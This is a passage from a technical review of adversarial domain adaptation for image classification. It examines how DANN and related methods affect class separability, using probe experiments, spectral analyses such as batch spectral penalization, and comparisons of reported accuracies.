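Label shift is the easiest condition to check. Tachet des Combes and colleagues had to remove examples from the standard datasets to create large shifts because the originals are fairly balanced. On the unmodified Office-31, using the true class weights raised DANN's average accuracy from 82.7% to 85.3%. Label shift therefore accounts for some of DANN's errors there, but most must have another cause.

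Indirect evidence also suggests that good invariant features exist for some real tasks. Johansson and colleagues cite transfer from plain handwritten digits to digits laid over colour photographs. No source image closely resembles a target image, yet earlier methods had exceeded 80% accuracy without target labels, compared with more than 55% for training on source data alone and more than 95% for training with target labels.

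The same researchers tested whether DANN destroys class information or only misplaces it. They removed more and more digit classes from the target while keeping all ten in the source. Each time, they trained a DANN, froze its features, and fitted a new classifier with target labels. When both domains were plain digits, DANN's own classifier got steadily worse as the class shares diverged. With the photographic backgrounds, DANN's classifier did better than source-only training at first but ended up no better. The classifier fitted with target labels did almost as well as a network trained fully on the target, so in this experiment the features kept nearly all the class information and the errors came from misaligned classes. Digits are easy to separate, though, and heavy alignment might lose more of the information needed to tell apart 65 classes of household objects.

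Very strong alignment can be harmful even when it is done class by class. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) studies a related problem, in which training uses several labelled domains and no target data. It proves that matching the classes across every pair of domains matches them across all domains together. Its experiment on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, varied the weight on that matching. Target accuracy peaked at a weight of 0.01. At a weight of 10, the differences between domains within each class had almost vanished, and target accuracy collapsed. The experiment covers one diagnostic split of one dataset, but the result is what one would expect if the features had moved towards the constant map, which matches every class perfectly.

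## Tests of class separation on frozen features

Two papers at the same 2019 conference tested whether adversarial alignment reduces class separation in trained networks. Both came from the School of Software at Tsinghua University, with Mingsheng Long and Jianmin Wang as co-authors. In each study, the researchers froze the features of a DANN and of an unadapted network, then trained new classifiers on them using true labels from both domains. The classifiers made more errors on the DANN's features.

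### The measurements of 2019

Chen and colleagues compared features from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with features from a DANN built on the same network. They computed the scatter ratio on four Office-31 tasks: from Amazon pictures to webcam pictures, from Amazon to SLR, and the reverse of each. They left out transfer between webcam and SLR pictures, which are nearly alike. The ratio was lower for DANN than for ResNet-50. They also trained a small neural network as a probe, with labels from both domains, and its error rate was higher on DANN's features.

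Both results appear only as bar charts, so their sizes can be read only roughly. The axis for the probe's error ends at 0.35, whereas random guessing among 31 categories would give an error of about 0.97, so even the worse set of features kept most of the class information. DANN also improved target accuracy on all four tasks, by between 5.7 points (SLR to Amazon) and 13.6 points (Amazon to webcam), so the gains from alignment outweighed any loss of class separation.

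*Transferable Adversarial Training* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2019) estimated the ideal joint error on the synthetic-to-real task of VisDA-2017 for ResNet-50, DANN and maximum classifier discrepancy (MCD), an adversarial method with no domain discriminator. MCD puts two classifiers on one feature extractor. It trains the classifiers to make predictions that differ as much as possible on target images while staying correct on source images, then trains the extractor to remove the difference.

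The estimate, from a probe trained on the labels of both domains, was substantially higher for DANN and MCD than for ResNet-50, though again only a bar chart shows the size of the difference. MCD aligns the domains without a discriminator, so the increase isn't specific to DANN's method of alignment.

The ranking by target accuracy was the reverse: 40.2% for ResNet-50, 63.7% for DANN and 69.2% for MCD. The source-trained classifier did worst on the ResNet-50 features, where a shared classifier could do best. This is consistent with the Ben-David bound, in which a fall in the divergence can outweigh a rise in the joint error. A higher joint error is therefore a poor guide to choosing a method.

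Alignment was far from complete, at least on the two Office-31 tasks for which Liu and colleagues gave A-distances. From webcam to Amazon pictures, the distance fell from 1.86 for ResNet-50 to 1.44 for DANN. This means that a newly trained discriminator's error rate rose from 3.5% to 14%, so it could still identify the domain of most images. From SLR to webcam, the distance fell only from 1.27 to 1.23.

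Liu and colleagues also examined the weight matrices of the layers that produce the adapted features. A weight matrix's singular values measure how strongly it stretches its input along different directions. If two of them are 10 and 0.1, a one-unit difference between two images becomes 10 units along the first direction and 0.1 units along the second. DANN's singular values varied more than ResNet-50's and had a heavier tail, which Liu and colleagues interpret as a sign that alignment had distorted the features.

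The singular values of the weight matrices are weaker evidence than the joint error. They don't show which directions separate cars from trucks, and a classifier can make up for a shrunken direction by giving it a larger weight. Only a singular value of exactly zero removes information for good. But very uneven stretching makes a probe harder to train, so part of the higher joint error could come from probes that had not found the best classifier. The singular values of the features themselves, which Chen and colleagues analysed, are more relevant to class separation.

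### Adapting only the classifier

Liu and colleagues concluded that it would be safer not to change the features. Their method, Transferable Adversarial Training (TAT), trains only a small classifier and a domain discriminator on feature vectors from a fixed extractor, so the ideal joint error can't rise.

To bridge the domains, TAT creates artificial feature vectors. It starts from a real target vector $f_t^0$ and moves it in steps that raise the discriminator's loss $\ell_d$, which carries it towards the region where source vectors lie:

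$$f_t^{k+1}=f_t^{k}+\beta\,\nabla\ell_d(f_t^{k})-\gamma\,\nabla\ell_2(f_t^{k},f_t^{0}).$$

The last term keeps the vector close to its starting point. Ten steps are typical, and the image experiments used $\beta=5$ and $\gamma=1$. Source vectors move by the same rule, plus a term that raises the classifier's loss on them.

The classifier then has to label each moved source vector correctly. Target vectors have no labels, so the classifier has to give the same prediction before and after the move. If the vector of a synthetic car moves towards those of the real images and the classifier must still label it a car, the decision boundary has to extend sensibly into that region. The discriminator also trains on the moved vectors, which keeps the process stable.

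The table gives average accuracies in percent. ImageCLEF-DA has 12 classes shared by three photograph collections. CDAN, the conditional domain adversarial network, is a variant of DANN that also conditions the discriminator on the classifier's predictions.

| Dataset | ResNet-50 | DANN | CDAN | TAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-31 | 76.1 | 82.7 | 87.5 | 88.4 |
| ImageCLEF-DA | 80.7 | 85.0 | 87.1 | 88.9 |
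| Office-Home | 46.1 | 57.6 | 63.8 | 65.8 |
| VisDA-2017 | 40.2 | 63.7 | 70.0 | 71.9 |

TAT also beat DANN on product reviews, 82.4% to 76.3%, with raw word counts as input. With features from a denoising autoencoder instead, DANN scored 81.3%, slightly below the autoencoder method alone (82.3%).

These results show that good adaptation doesn't require aligned features, since a classifier on fixed features can beat DANN by four to eight points on images. But DANN's lower accuracy may not come from lost class separation, because TAT also trains on deliberately difficult examples, which is itself a strong regularizer. When Liu and colleagues removed the discriminator's gradient, so that nothing pushed the vectors towards the other domain, accuracy on Office-31 was still 86.8%. Most of the lead over DANN therefore didn't depend on bridging the domains. Applying the same training to DANN's frozen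 features would show how much of the rest is due to the features.

CDAN's results also count against the stronger reading, that changing the features is the main handicap. CDAN changes the features adversarially, as DANN does, so it should have suffered too, yet it came within two points of TAT on every image dataset.

Liu and colleagues computed the A-distances for TAT on the artificial vectors. They report 1.06 from SLR to webcam and 1.04 from webcam to Amazon, the lowest of any method in their comparison. But TAT never changes the real images' features, so those were no closer together than before.

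### What each probe can detect

A network can misclassify target images because the features no longer contain the class, because the classes sit in conflicting places in the two domains, or because the classifier learned a rule that only works on the source. Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, turned these possibilities into a decomposition of the error. They studied domain generalization, where training uses several labelled domains and no data from the target, but the definitions carry over. With one source and one target, they need four error rates:

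- $e_0$, the error of the network's own classifier on the source;
- $e_1$, the target error of a probe trained on target labels alone;
- $e_2$, the target error of a probe trained on the labels of both domains;
- $e_3$, the error of the network's own classifier on the target.

The target error is then a sum of steps from one rate to the next:

$$e_3=e_0+(e_1-e_0)+(e_2-e_1)+(e_3-e_2).$$

Suppose the four rates are 0.02, 0.08, 0.15 and 0.36. Of the 36 points of target error, 2 are errors the network already makes on the source. Another 6 arise because the target classes are harder to separate in these features, even for a classifier trained on them. Conflicting class positions add 7, and the remaining 21 arise because training on the source did not find a classifier that would have worked better on the target. Only the 6 points would be evidence of lost information, and even they could partly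 reflect target images that were harder to begin with. Attributing the loss to alignment requires comparing $e_1$ with and without alignment.

Both 2019 studies used a joint probe, so their results do not distinguish lost class information from conflicting class positions in the two domains. A rise in joint error like the one Liu and colleagues measured could therefore occur even if the classes remained perfectly separable within each domain, as in the sliding example of Zhao and colleagues. The scatter ratio is ambiguous in the same way if it is computed over both domains together. When webcam mugs lie far from Amazon mugs, the within-class scatter of mugs is large even if each group is compact.

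This may explain an apparent conflict with the digit experiment of Johansson and colleagues, who used a target-only probe and found little loss of class information. If DANN mostly moves classes to the wrong places, both findings are correct, and a few target labels would repair much of the damage.

The main source of error seems to depend on the data. On coloured handwritten digits, Galstyan and colleagues found that each domain's classes stayed almost perfectly separable under most methods, yet the error on new domains usually exceeded 0.8. Nearly all of this error came from classes whose positions conflicted across domains and from classifiers that didn't transfer. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from five hospitals, labelled by whether they contain tumour, the largest part of the better models' error came from inseparability, meaning that even a classifier trained on the new hospital's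 labels made mistakes.

In the same experiments, the joint probe had an error of 0.123 on the validation hospital for one set of frozen features, while a classifier trained on those features without any labels from that hospital reached 0.097. The best possible classifier can't be worse than that, so the probe overestimated the lowest achievable error by at least 2.6 points. Such overestimation could also explain a small difference between two bars in a probe chart, though probably not the "substantial" gap on VisDA.

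### The unadapted baseline

A larger problem with the 2019 comparisons is that the baseline network in the joint-error test seems to have had no training on the synthetic images. Liu and colleagues describe it as ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. They also state that it has the same joint error as TAT, which takes its features directly from the ImageNet network.

If the baseline was an ImageNet network never trained on the source, DANN differed from it in two ways: it had trained on source labels, and it had aligned the domains. Training on source labels can by itself erode features that the source doesn't need. This is a particular problem on VisDA-2017, because its target images are real photographs, like those in ImageNet. A network that has never been trained on synthetic renderings keeps features suited to photographs, which helps a probe on the target half of the joint error. Even a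 baseline trained on the source may keep more of its ImageNet features than DANN does, since the adversarial loss further changes the extractor. The right control is DANN with $\lambda=0$, trained for equally long on the same labels.

On Camelyon17, Galstyan and colleagues trained a network with the ordinary class loss and no alignment term. After a few epochs, its features still became harder to tell apart by hospital, and class separability on the unseen hospitals fell. They then froze a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet without labels and trained only a classifier on its features. Error on the test hospital was 0.070, compared with 0.287 for the network trained from scratch. The two networks also differed in architecture and pretraining, so the gap can't be credited to freezing alone. Galstyan and colleagues leave open whether invariance caused the loss of separability or only accompanied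 it. Either way, ordinary training can produce the pattern that the 2019 papers attribute to alignment.

*Interventional Domain Adaptation* (2020) comes closer to providing the missing control. It used AlexNet, an older and smaller network than ResNet-50, and trained a two-layer probe on labels from both domains. DANN increased the joint error on transfer from Amazon to webcam pictures and from webcam pictures to three other collections. The baseline appears to be features learned from source labels only, which would mean that alignment itself caused some of the increase. The paper's own adaptation method raised the joint error negligibly on the first task and lowered it on the second, so adapting features does not inevitably increase it.

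### Later measurements

Xiao and Zhang (2021), in *Dynamic Weighted Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, avoided having to choose a baseline by following networks through training. They tracked the scatter ratio and the distance between the domains' average feature vectors while adapting from USPS to MNIST, two collections of handwritten digits. As DANN trained, the domains moved closer together and the ratio fell. MCD preserved the ratio better, but from the 25th epoch the ratio also declined while the distance kept shrinking.

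This result is useful independent support, and the timing for MCD suggests that alignment may do harm only when it continues too long. However, the result covers one easy task, and without a matching curve for source-only training, it can't rule out that the ratio would have declined without alignment.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, repeated Chen and colleagues' joint probe with a linear classifier. They compared DANN with their own method, which pulls together features that share a label or a provisional label, and their method had a significantly lower joint error. The comparison didn't include an unadapted network, so it doesn't replicate the original finding, but it does indicate that adapted features can be more separable than DANN's.

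*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Image Classification via Structure-Conditioned Adversarial Learning* (2021) measured the target part of the joint error and reported that DANN reduced it, which would contradict the other results. But it then explained that higher error means weaker discriminability, as if the error had risen, so the wording is too ambiguous to count as evidence for either side. *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) said it was unclear how much the joint error increases in practice and assumed that it stays small.

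More recent studies have examined strong pretrained features before alignment. In *Feature-Space Planes Searcher*, Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) froze a ResNet and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, and trained linear classifiers on labels from both domains for Office-31, Office-Home and VisDA-2017. On most tasks, these classifiers were more accurate than current adaptation methods. The comparison deliberately favors the classifiers, which used target labels that the adaptation methods did not. But it shows that the ideal joint error is usually low, because the pretrained features already allow a single linear boundary to work well in both domains.

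That boundary is hard to find without target labels. Cheng and colleagues adjust only the linear classifier, as Liu and colleagues did, but they use a different signal. Their loss favours confident predictions on individual target images. It also favours an even spread of predictions over the classes, so that the classifier doesn't put every image in one class. This assumes that the target classes are about equally common, which label shift can make false. To reduce the effect, they also give less weight to examples from dense regions. The method was competitive on the standard benchmarks.

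*Decision Boundaries Matter* (2026) applies a target-only probe to a different task, fake image detection. The extractor was trained on source data and then frozen. In each of 14 target domains, a linear classifier was trained on 80% of the labelled examples and tested once, at the end, on the other 20%. Average accuracy was 93.76%. Evidently, the features learned from source data kept real and fake images mostly linearly separable in domains the extractor had not seen.

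Neither study applied its probe to DANN features. Both strengthen the case that large pretrained networks have a lot of class separation to lose and less need for alignment. But they don't measure how much class separation alignment would remove from a vision transformer, or from a model such as CLIP that learns from images paired with text.

Freezing the pretrained network does not by itself prevent the loss of class separation, because the trade-off can reappear in the layers that remain trainable. *Is Domain Adaptation Always Helpful?* (2026) describes a text sentiment model with a frozen backbone, followed by a two-layer projection and a classifier. The projection and classifier have about 6.3 million weights in total and are trained with source labels and a DANN loss. Because the DANN loss acts on the projection's 1,024-dimensional output, the projection can discard class information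 that the backbone still supplies. Probes before and after the projection would show how much it discards. The backbone's features never change, so training a new projection could recover the information.

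## Spectral analysis of aligned features

Probes made more errors on DANN's features than on unadapted ones. Chen and colleagues used singular value decomposition to look for which part of the features alignment damages, since error rates alone can't show this. They propose that the strongest directions in the features are similar across domains and survive alignment, while alignment suppresses the weaker directions, which hold much of the class detail.

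### From singular vectors to an explanation

The analysis uses four tables of feature vectors, covering source and target features from both a pretrained ResNet-50 and a DANN built on the same network. Chen and colleagues applied singular value decomposition to each table and compared the ten strongest directions. They divided each table's singular values by the largest one, so the curves show how quickly strength falls off within a table, regardless of the overall length of the vectors.

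They then matched the strongest source direction with the strongest target direction, the second with the second, and so on, and measured the corresponding angle for each pair. If $v_{s,i}$ and $v_{t,i}$ are the directions of rank $i$, each of length 1, then

$$\cos\psi_i=\lvert v_{s,i}^\top v_{t,i}\rvert.$$

The bars denote an absolute value, used because the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary. A cosine of 1 means the two directions coincide, and 0 means they are at right angles. An older measure, the principal angle, pairs directions to make the angles as small as possible, regardless of strength. Chen, Wang and colleagues rejected that pairing in *Catastrophic Forgetting Meets Negative Transfer* because strong and weak directions play different roles in a matrix.

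Only the strongest directions corresponded well between the domains. To see why this might matter, suppose that the strongest direction separates bulky objects from flat ones in both Amazon and webcam pictures. The discriminator learns little about the domain from it. A weaker direction might register the highlights that distinguish metal staplers from plastic tape dispensers. Studio lighting and an office lamp produce different highlights, so the discriminator can use them to identify the domain. The reversed gradient then makes the extractor respond less to highlights, which also makes staplers harder to distinguish from tape dispensers. Chen and colleagues call this the "over penalization" of the weaker directions.

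*Towards Category and Domain Alignment* adds that alignment should remove more useful detail from the target features than from the source features, because only the source has a classification loss to counteract the removal.

The spectra and angles are measurements, but the claim that the weaker directions hold the class detail is an inference. Geometry gives it some support, because 31 equally distant class averages span 30 directions and so can't fit into the top one or two. A more direct test would be to train one probe on only the strongest directions and another on the features with those directions removed. The claim is more cautious in the 2022 survey by Jiang and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the original study. There, the weaker directions "may reflect domain variations" and may also convey crucial class information.

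### Crowded spectra and shared means

Matching directions by rank can go wrong when two singular values are nearly equal. Suppose the source features have singular values of 5.0 along a shape direction and 4.9 along a colour direction, and the target features have these values swapped. Rank matching compares shape with colour twice and gives a cosine of 0 both times, even though the domains share both directions exactly. Principal angles would give a cosine of 1.

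Such swaps are plausible in the data of Chen and colleagues. Their chart of relative singular values has an axis from 0.4 to 1.0, so the tenth value was at least roughly 0.4 times the first. Neighbouring values therefore differed by no more than about 10% on average, and the choice of images in a batch could easily reorder them. Part of the poor match at lower ranks may therefore come from the measure. A good control would be to compute the same angles between two batches from one domain. If those cosines also fell at lower ranks, the decline across domains would be weak evidence of domain shift.

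The cosines are plotted on an axis from 0.20 to 0.60, so even the best-matched directions were about 50 degrees apart or more. Two random directions in a 256-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.06, so the weaker directions still matched far better than chance, and transferable and untransferable directions differ only in degree.

The average feature vector is another possible problem, because it can dominate the strongest direction unless researchers subtract it first. That direction would then correspond well across domains without containing anything useful for classification. A large average shared by both domains would also bring the first cosine close to 1 and cause a steep drop after the first singular value. The axes of the two charts suggest that neither happened, so a shared average probably doesn't explain the whole result on Office-31.

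The average of the features could matter more in object detection. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for One-stage Object Detector using Offsets to Bounding Box* (2022) applied both spectral measures to detectors and plotted the 20 largest singular values of their target features. Two detectors trained with earlier alignment methods had one dominant singular value followed by much smaller ones, unlike a detector trained with target labels. This is independent evidence that alignment can make a spectrum steeper, but a large average would produce the same pattern. Repeating the decomposition on centred features would distinguish between the two explanations.

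Features with a steep spectrum can still carry class information. Shrinking a weak direction leaves the scatter ratio along it unchanged, and no invertible linear transformation of the features changes the highest ratio achieved by any single direction. Chen and colleagues found a lower ratio for DANN, so alignment must have done more than weaken some directions relative to others. It could have moved the class averages closer together relative to the spread within classes, or shrunk some directions so close to zero that noise obscured them.

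The relative strength of feature directions can still affect how a classifier trains. For a linear classifier with squared loss, gradient descent corrects errors along a direction at a rate proportional to the square of that direction's singular value, so it learns a direction with singular value 1 a hundred times more slowly than one with singular value 10. A classifier that stops training early, or whose weights must stay small, may make little use of the weaker direction, even though a fully trained probe could use it.

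### Batch spectral penalization

Chen and colleagues turned the diagnosis into a training penalty, batch spectral penalization (BSP). For every batch, it adds up the $k$ largest squared singular values of the source features and of the target features:

$$L_{\text{bsp}}=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(\sigma_{s,i}^2+\sigma_{t,i}^2\right).$$

The extractor and the classifier then minimize

$$L_y-\lambda L_d+\beta L_{\text{bsp}},$$

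and the discriminator trains as before. The penalty needs no labels from either domain.

Suppose a batch has singular values 10, 2 and 1, and the class detail lies along the third direction. The squares are 100, 4 and 1, so the third direction holds 1/105 of the total, or about 1%. If the BSP penalty halves the first singular value, the squares become 25, 4 and 1, and the third direction's share rises to 1/30, or about 3%. The third singular value is still 1, so the class detail is more prominent only because the first singular value shrank.

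The derivative of $\sigma_1^2$ with respect to the feature table is $2\sigma_1u_1v_1^\top$, where the entries of $u_1$ are proportional to each image's component along the strongest direction, $v_1$. A small gradient descent step shrinks every image's component along $v_1$ by the same percentage and leaves the other directions unchanged. In a real network, the features come from shared weights, so the other directions change somewhat too.

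*Information-theoretic regularization for Multi-source Domain Adaptation* (Park and Lee, 2021) uses the weight $\beta=10^{-4}$ from Chen and colleagues and penalizes only the strongest direction ($k=1$). Even with this small weight, the penalty is not negligible, because the squared singular values add up over the batch. For example, 32 feature vectors of length 10 have squared lengths totaling 3,200. If the strongest direction accounts for half of that total, the penalty is 0.16 for each domain, about the same as the classification loss when a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.85. Doubling the batch size would double the penalty, so a weight that suits one batch size may not suit another.

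The extractor can also lower the penalty more easily by shrinking all its features at once. Halving singular values of 10, 2 and 1 to 5, 1 and 0.5 leaves their shares of the total unchanged but cuts the penalty to a quarter. The class loss counteracts this to some extent, because shorter feature vectors give less confident predictions unless the classifier's weights grow. BSP therefore works partly as a penalty on feature length, whereas adaptive feature norm (AFN), a competing method, encourages longer features.

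### The gain over stronger baselines

On Office-31, Chen and colleagues reported that BSP raised DANN's average accuracy from 82.2% to 87.7%. Most of the gain came from transfer out of the Amazon domain, where accuracy rose 11.0 points on webcam pictures and 10.3 points on SLR pictures. Between webcam and SLR pictures, where DANN's accuracy was already 97% or higher, BSP added about one point in each direction.

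With the spectral penalty, CDAN rose from 86.6% to 88.5%. This is a smaller gain, and a version of CDAN that gives uncertain examples less weight had already reached 87.7% without the penalty.

Later implementations showed that the DANN baseline in these comparisons was weak. The *image classification* page of Transfer-Learn, a code library from the Tsinghua group, lists accuracies for DANN with and without BSP in a common implementation, next to the figures from the original papers. The VisDA-2017 values are averages over the 12 classes.

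| Dataset | DANN, original | DANN with BSP, original | DANN, re-run | DANN with BSP, re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-31 | 82.2 | 87.7 | 86.1 | 87.8 |
| Office-Home | 57.6 | 64.9 | 65.2 | 67.6 |
| VisDA-2017 | 57.4 | 75.9 | 79.5 | 80.5 |

BSP's gain over DANN shrank from 5.5 to 1.7 points on Office-31, from 7.3 to 2.4 on Office-Home, and from 18.5 to 1.0 on VisDA-2017. On Office-31, BSP's accuracy hardly changed between the two implementations, while DANN's improved. Most of the original advantage seems to have come from poorly trained baselines.

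BSP's gains are fairly consistent on Office-Home, where it raised accuracy on 11 of the 12 transfer tasks, by up to 5.2 points, and lowered it by 0.4 points on the other. Its results on digits are erratic. It added 4.0 points from MNIST to USPS and 2.6 points from USPS to MNIST, but lowered accuracy from 90.8% to 84.2% when transferring from street-view house numbers to MNIST. The library's maintainers warn that adversarial methods give unstable results even with a fixed random seed. They averaged three runs on Office-31 and VisDA-2017 but don't mention doing so for digits, so one bad run could explain the drop.

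This instability also makes the small gains hard to interpret. DALIB, an earlier version of the library, lists 86.4% for DANN and 88.7% for CDAN on Office-31, while the later page lists 86.1% and 87.7%. The one-point difference for CDAN, between two sets of runs by the same developers, isn't much smaller than BSP's 1.7-point gain over DANN. DALIB's figure for plain CDAN is also slightly higher than the 88.5% that Chen and colleagues reported for CDAN with BSP, so it's unclear whether BSP helps a well-trained CDAN on Office-31.

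Park and Lee tested BSP independently, merging every domain except the target into one labelled source for training. They repeated each experiment four times. BSP raised DANN's average accuracy from 87.5% to 88.7% on Office-31 and from 69.4% to 71.3% on Office-Home. Together with the library's figures, these results make it likely that BSP gives a real gain of one to two and a half points on these object datasets.

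Even if batch spectral penalization (BSP) were certain to improve accuracy, that wouldn't confirm the explanation behind it. The penalty shortens feature vectors, which may limit overconfidence on source images, and it changes the discriminator's input. Either effect could raise accuracy without restoring class detail in the weaker directions. Two controls would help distinguish these explanations. One would apply a penalty of equal size to the total squared length of the features, and the other would penalize the second or third strongest direction instead of the strongest. If both worked as well as BSP, the special role of the strongest direction would be doubtful.

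### Domain information and poorer features

Park and Lee approached the same problem from information theory, and their account doesn't depend on comparing angles. Let $Z$ stand for the features and $V$ for the domain label. The information that the features carry about the domain is

$$I(Z;V)=H(Z)-H(Z\mid V),$$

where $H(Z)$ is the entropy of the features, a measure of how varied they are, and $H(Z\mid V)$ is the variety that remains once the domain is known. Adversarial alignment pushes $I(Z;V)$ down. The intended way to do so is to make the two domains' features overlap. But $I(Z;V)$ can't exceed $H(Z)$, so making the features less varied also works, and the constant map is the extreme case.

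This could hurt the target in particular. Suppose that mugs and staplers are equally common in both domains, and that one feature switches on when a mug's dark interior is visible. It is on for 30% of Amazon mugs, 90% of webcam mugs and no staplers. The feature carries 0.08 bits of information about the domain, and its information about the class is 0.17 bits in Amazon pictures and 0.76 bits in webcam pictures. If the extractor drops the feature, the domain information disappears. Because the class loss depends on Amazon pictures alone, it reflects only the loss of 0.17 bits, while the target loses more than four times as much. A better extractor would learn to detect the interior equally well in both domains, but that is harder than ignoring it.

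The entropy of high-dimensional features is hard to estimate, so Park and Lee used the entropy of the singular values instead. This spectral entropy is usually defined as $-\sum_ip_i\log p_i$, where $p_i=\sigma_i^2/\sum_j\sigma_j^2$ is each direction's share of the total squared strength. It is low when a few directions dominate. For singular values 10, 2 and 1, it is 0.31 bits. Halving the first value raises it to 0.77 bits, and three equal values would give the maximum of 1.58 bits.

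Models were adapted from SLR pictures to either webcam pictures, a small shift, or Amazon pictures, a large one, without any spectral penalty. Spectral entropy fell significantly in both the source and target features, especially early in training. It fell further in the source features when the target was Amazon.

That last comparison is useful because it controls for training on source labels, which the 2019 probe studies seem not to have done. Both runs used the same SLR pictures with the same labels, and only the unlabelled target differed. Source training therefore can't explain why the source features became poorer in one run than in the other, but alignment with a more distant target can. The evidence is limited to a chart for one source domain, though.

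Features can have low spectral entropy and still separate classes well. If every mug is at $+1$ and every stapler at $-1$ on a single line, the spectral entropy is zero and the two classes are perfectly separated. Park and Lee argue on theoretical grounds that $H(Z)$ limits how much information the features can carry about the class, so a fall in entropy can raise the ideal joint error. This is correct, but the limit matters only when it is low. Identifying one of 31 equally common classes takes just under 5 bits, and features can lose a lot of variety before $H(Z)$ falls that far. Their finding shows that alignment simplifies the features, but showing that the simplification removed class information would require a probe on the same networks.

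Because entropy fell most at the start of training, Park and Lee proposed starting with strong BSP and weakening it over time, while raising the alignment weight from a low value. (The paper's formulas swap the two schedules, apparently by mistake.) They tested the parts separately on Office-31. Each column shows accuracy in percent for one target domain, with the other two domains as sources.

| Alignment weight | Spectral penalty | Amazon | SLR | Webcam | Average |
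|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | None | 70.0 | 99.5 | 98.1 | 89.2 |
| Constant | Constant | 74.7 | 98.7 | 96.2 | 89.9 |
| Constant | Fading | 75.0 | 99.7 | 98.1 | 90.9 |
| Growing | None | 74.7 | 99.5 | 98.5 | 90.9 |
| Growing | Fading | 76.2 | 99.2 | 98.4 | 91.3 |

Constant BSP helped on Amazon, the difficult target, but lowered performance by 0.8 points on SLR and 1.9 points on webcam pictures. Park and Lee conclude that the standard penalty over-regularizes when the domains are already close. This fits the spectral account, because in that case there is little damage to repair and the penalty suppresses directions that transfer well.

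In the fourth row, growing the alignment weight without a spectral penalty brought the same improvement on Amazon as constant BSP did. Much of BSP's gain there may therefore have come from offsetting strong alignment early in training, when the extractor receives noisy signals from an untrained discriminator. The original DANN already used a growing weight for this reason. Adding the fading penalty to it gained another 1.5 points on Amazon but lost 0.3 and 0.1 on the other two targets. On Office-Home, the same addition raised the average from 73.1% to 74.1%, with gains on all four targets.

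### Matching the two spectra

In *Bridging Adversarial and Statistical Domain Transfer via Spectral Adaptation Networks*, Raab, Väth and colleagues accept most of the diagnosis but find it counterintuitive to weaken the most transferable features in a method whose purpose is transfer. They divide the spectrum into three bands. Large singular values correspond to transferable features, medium ones to features that distinguish the classes, and small ones to domain-specific features. Their loss pulls the source and target singular values together in the upper two bands and is meant to shrink the source values in the lowest band.

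With $\sigma_i$ for the source values, $\tau_i$ for the target values, $n$ for their number and $k$ for the size of the lowest band, the loss is

$$L_{\text{RS}}=\sum_{i\le n-k}(\sigma_i-\tau_i)^2+\sum_{i>n-k}(\sigma_i^2-\tau_i)^2.$$

If the strongest direction has strength 10 in the source and 6 in the target, BSP reduces both numbers, whereas the loss proposed by Raab and colleagues lowers the 10 and raises the 6 until they are equal.

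Source and target features can have equal singular values and still differ. Suppose source features have strength 10 along one axis and 1 along another, while target features have the strengths reversed. The two spectra are identical, but a discriminator could easily tell the domains apart. Raab and colleagues argue that aligning the spectra also aligns the feature covariances. This holds only if the directions already match, which the adversarial part of the training has to ensure.

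The second sum doesn't always work as intended, either. It lowers a source value only when $\sigma_i^2$ is greater than $\tau_i$. If both values are 0.5, $\sigma_i^2$ is 0.25, and gradient descent raises the source value and lowers the target value.

Raab and colleagues built their method on CDAN and report better accuracy than competing methods on standard benchmarks. The method also stabilizes the discriminator by dividing each of its weight matrices by that matrix's largest singular value, so the improvement can't be attributed to matching the spectra alone. The method matters here mainly because it tries to protect class detail without weakening the shared directions. If that works, it could address the loss of discriminability that Chen and colleagues identified without suppressing those directions as BSP does.

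### Penalizing the weakest directions

Research on fine-tuning supports the idea that the weakest directions are harmful. In fine-tuning, a pretrained network trains further on labelled target data, without access to the original source data. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, using 15%, 30%, 50% or all of the training images in MIT Indoors 67, a set of indoor scenes in 67 categories.

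They first tested a penalty that keeps the weights close to their pretrained values. It gave a higher error rate than ordinary weight decay, which only keeps weights small, and the difference was greatest when training images were scarce. Some pretrained knowledge was evidently harmful, and to find it they computed corresponding angles between the weights before and after fine-tuning. Directions of every strength changed little in the lower layers, but only the strong ones changed little in the higher layers.

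They also decomposed the features of the four fine-tuned networks. The more images a network had trained on, the smaller its smallest singular values were. Networks with more data generalize better, so the researchers concluded that the weakest directions mostly reflect variation that doesn't transfer, and that a network with enough data suppresses them unaided. Their method, batch spectral shrinkage, imitates this when data is scarce by penalizing the $k$ smallest squared singular values:

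$$L_{\text{bss}}=\eta\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_{-i}^2,$$

where $\sigma_{-i}$ is the $i$-th smallest singular value and $\eta$ is the weight of the penalty. They report that it improved several fine-tuning methods, especially with few training examples. The comparison across training-set sizes is only correlational, since a network that trains on more images differs in many other ways too.

In 2019, much the same team published one method that penalizes the largest singular values and another that penalizes the smallest. A single training run could use both penalties, partly because they apply to different directions. A batch of 48 images has up to 48 singular values. BSP with $k=1$ reduces only the first, to help those that follow it, and the published spectra cover the top ten. Shrinkage reduces the smallest values.

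Whether target labels are available matters even more. In fine-tuning, the class loss is computed on target images, so training tends to strengthen a weak direction if it helps separate two kinds of room. The directions that stay weak are then probably of little use. In unsupervised adaptation, a target direction can be weak because it is useless or because alignment has suppressed it, and there are no target labels to help distinguish the two. Shrinking the weakest directions could then remove the detail that BSP is meant to protect. The loss proposed by Raab and colleagues carries some of this risk. They designed it to shrink the weakest source directions, where source labels offer some protection, but they point out that the corresponding target values shrink as well.

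## Experiments on feature norms

BSP shortens feature vectors along their strongest direction. Adaptive feature norm (AFN), a method from the same period, also raised target accuracy, but by lengthening feature vectors (a vector's norm is its length). Xu, Li and colleagues (2018) described it in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*. According to the code page, *AFN*, the final version of the paper appeared in 2019 as *Larger Norm More Transferable*.

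### Short target features before any alignment

Xu and colleagues plotted the source and target features of a model trained only on the synthetic source images of VisDA-2017. In the plot, distance from the centre shows a feature's norm. The target features had much smaller norms than the source features and crowded together near the origin. Xu and colleagues argue that a small change of angle there is enough to change the predicted class.

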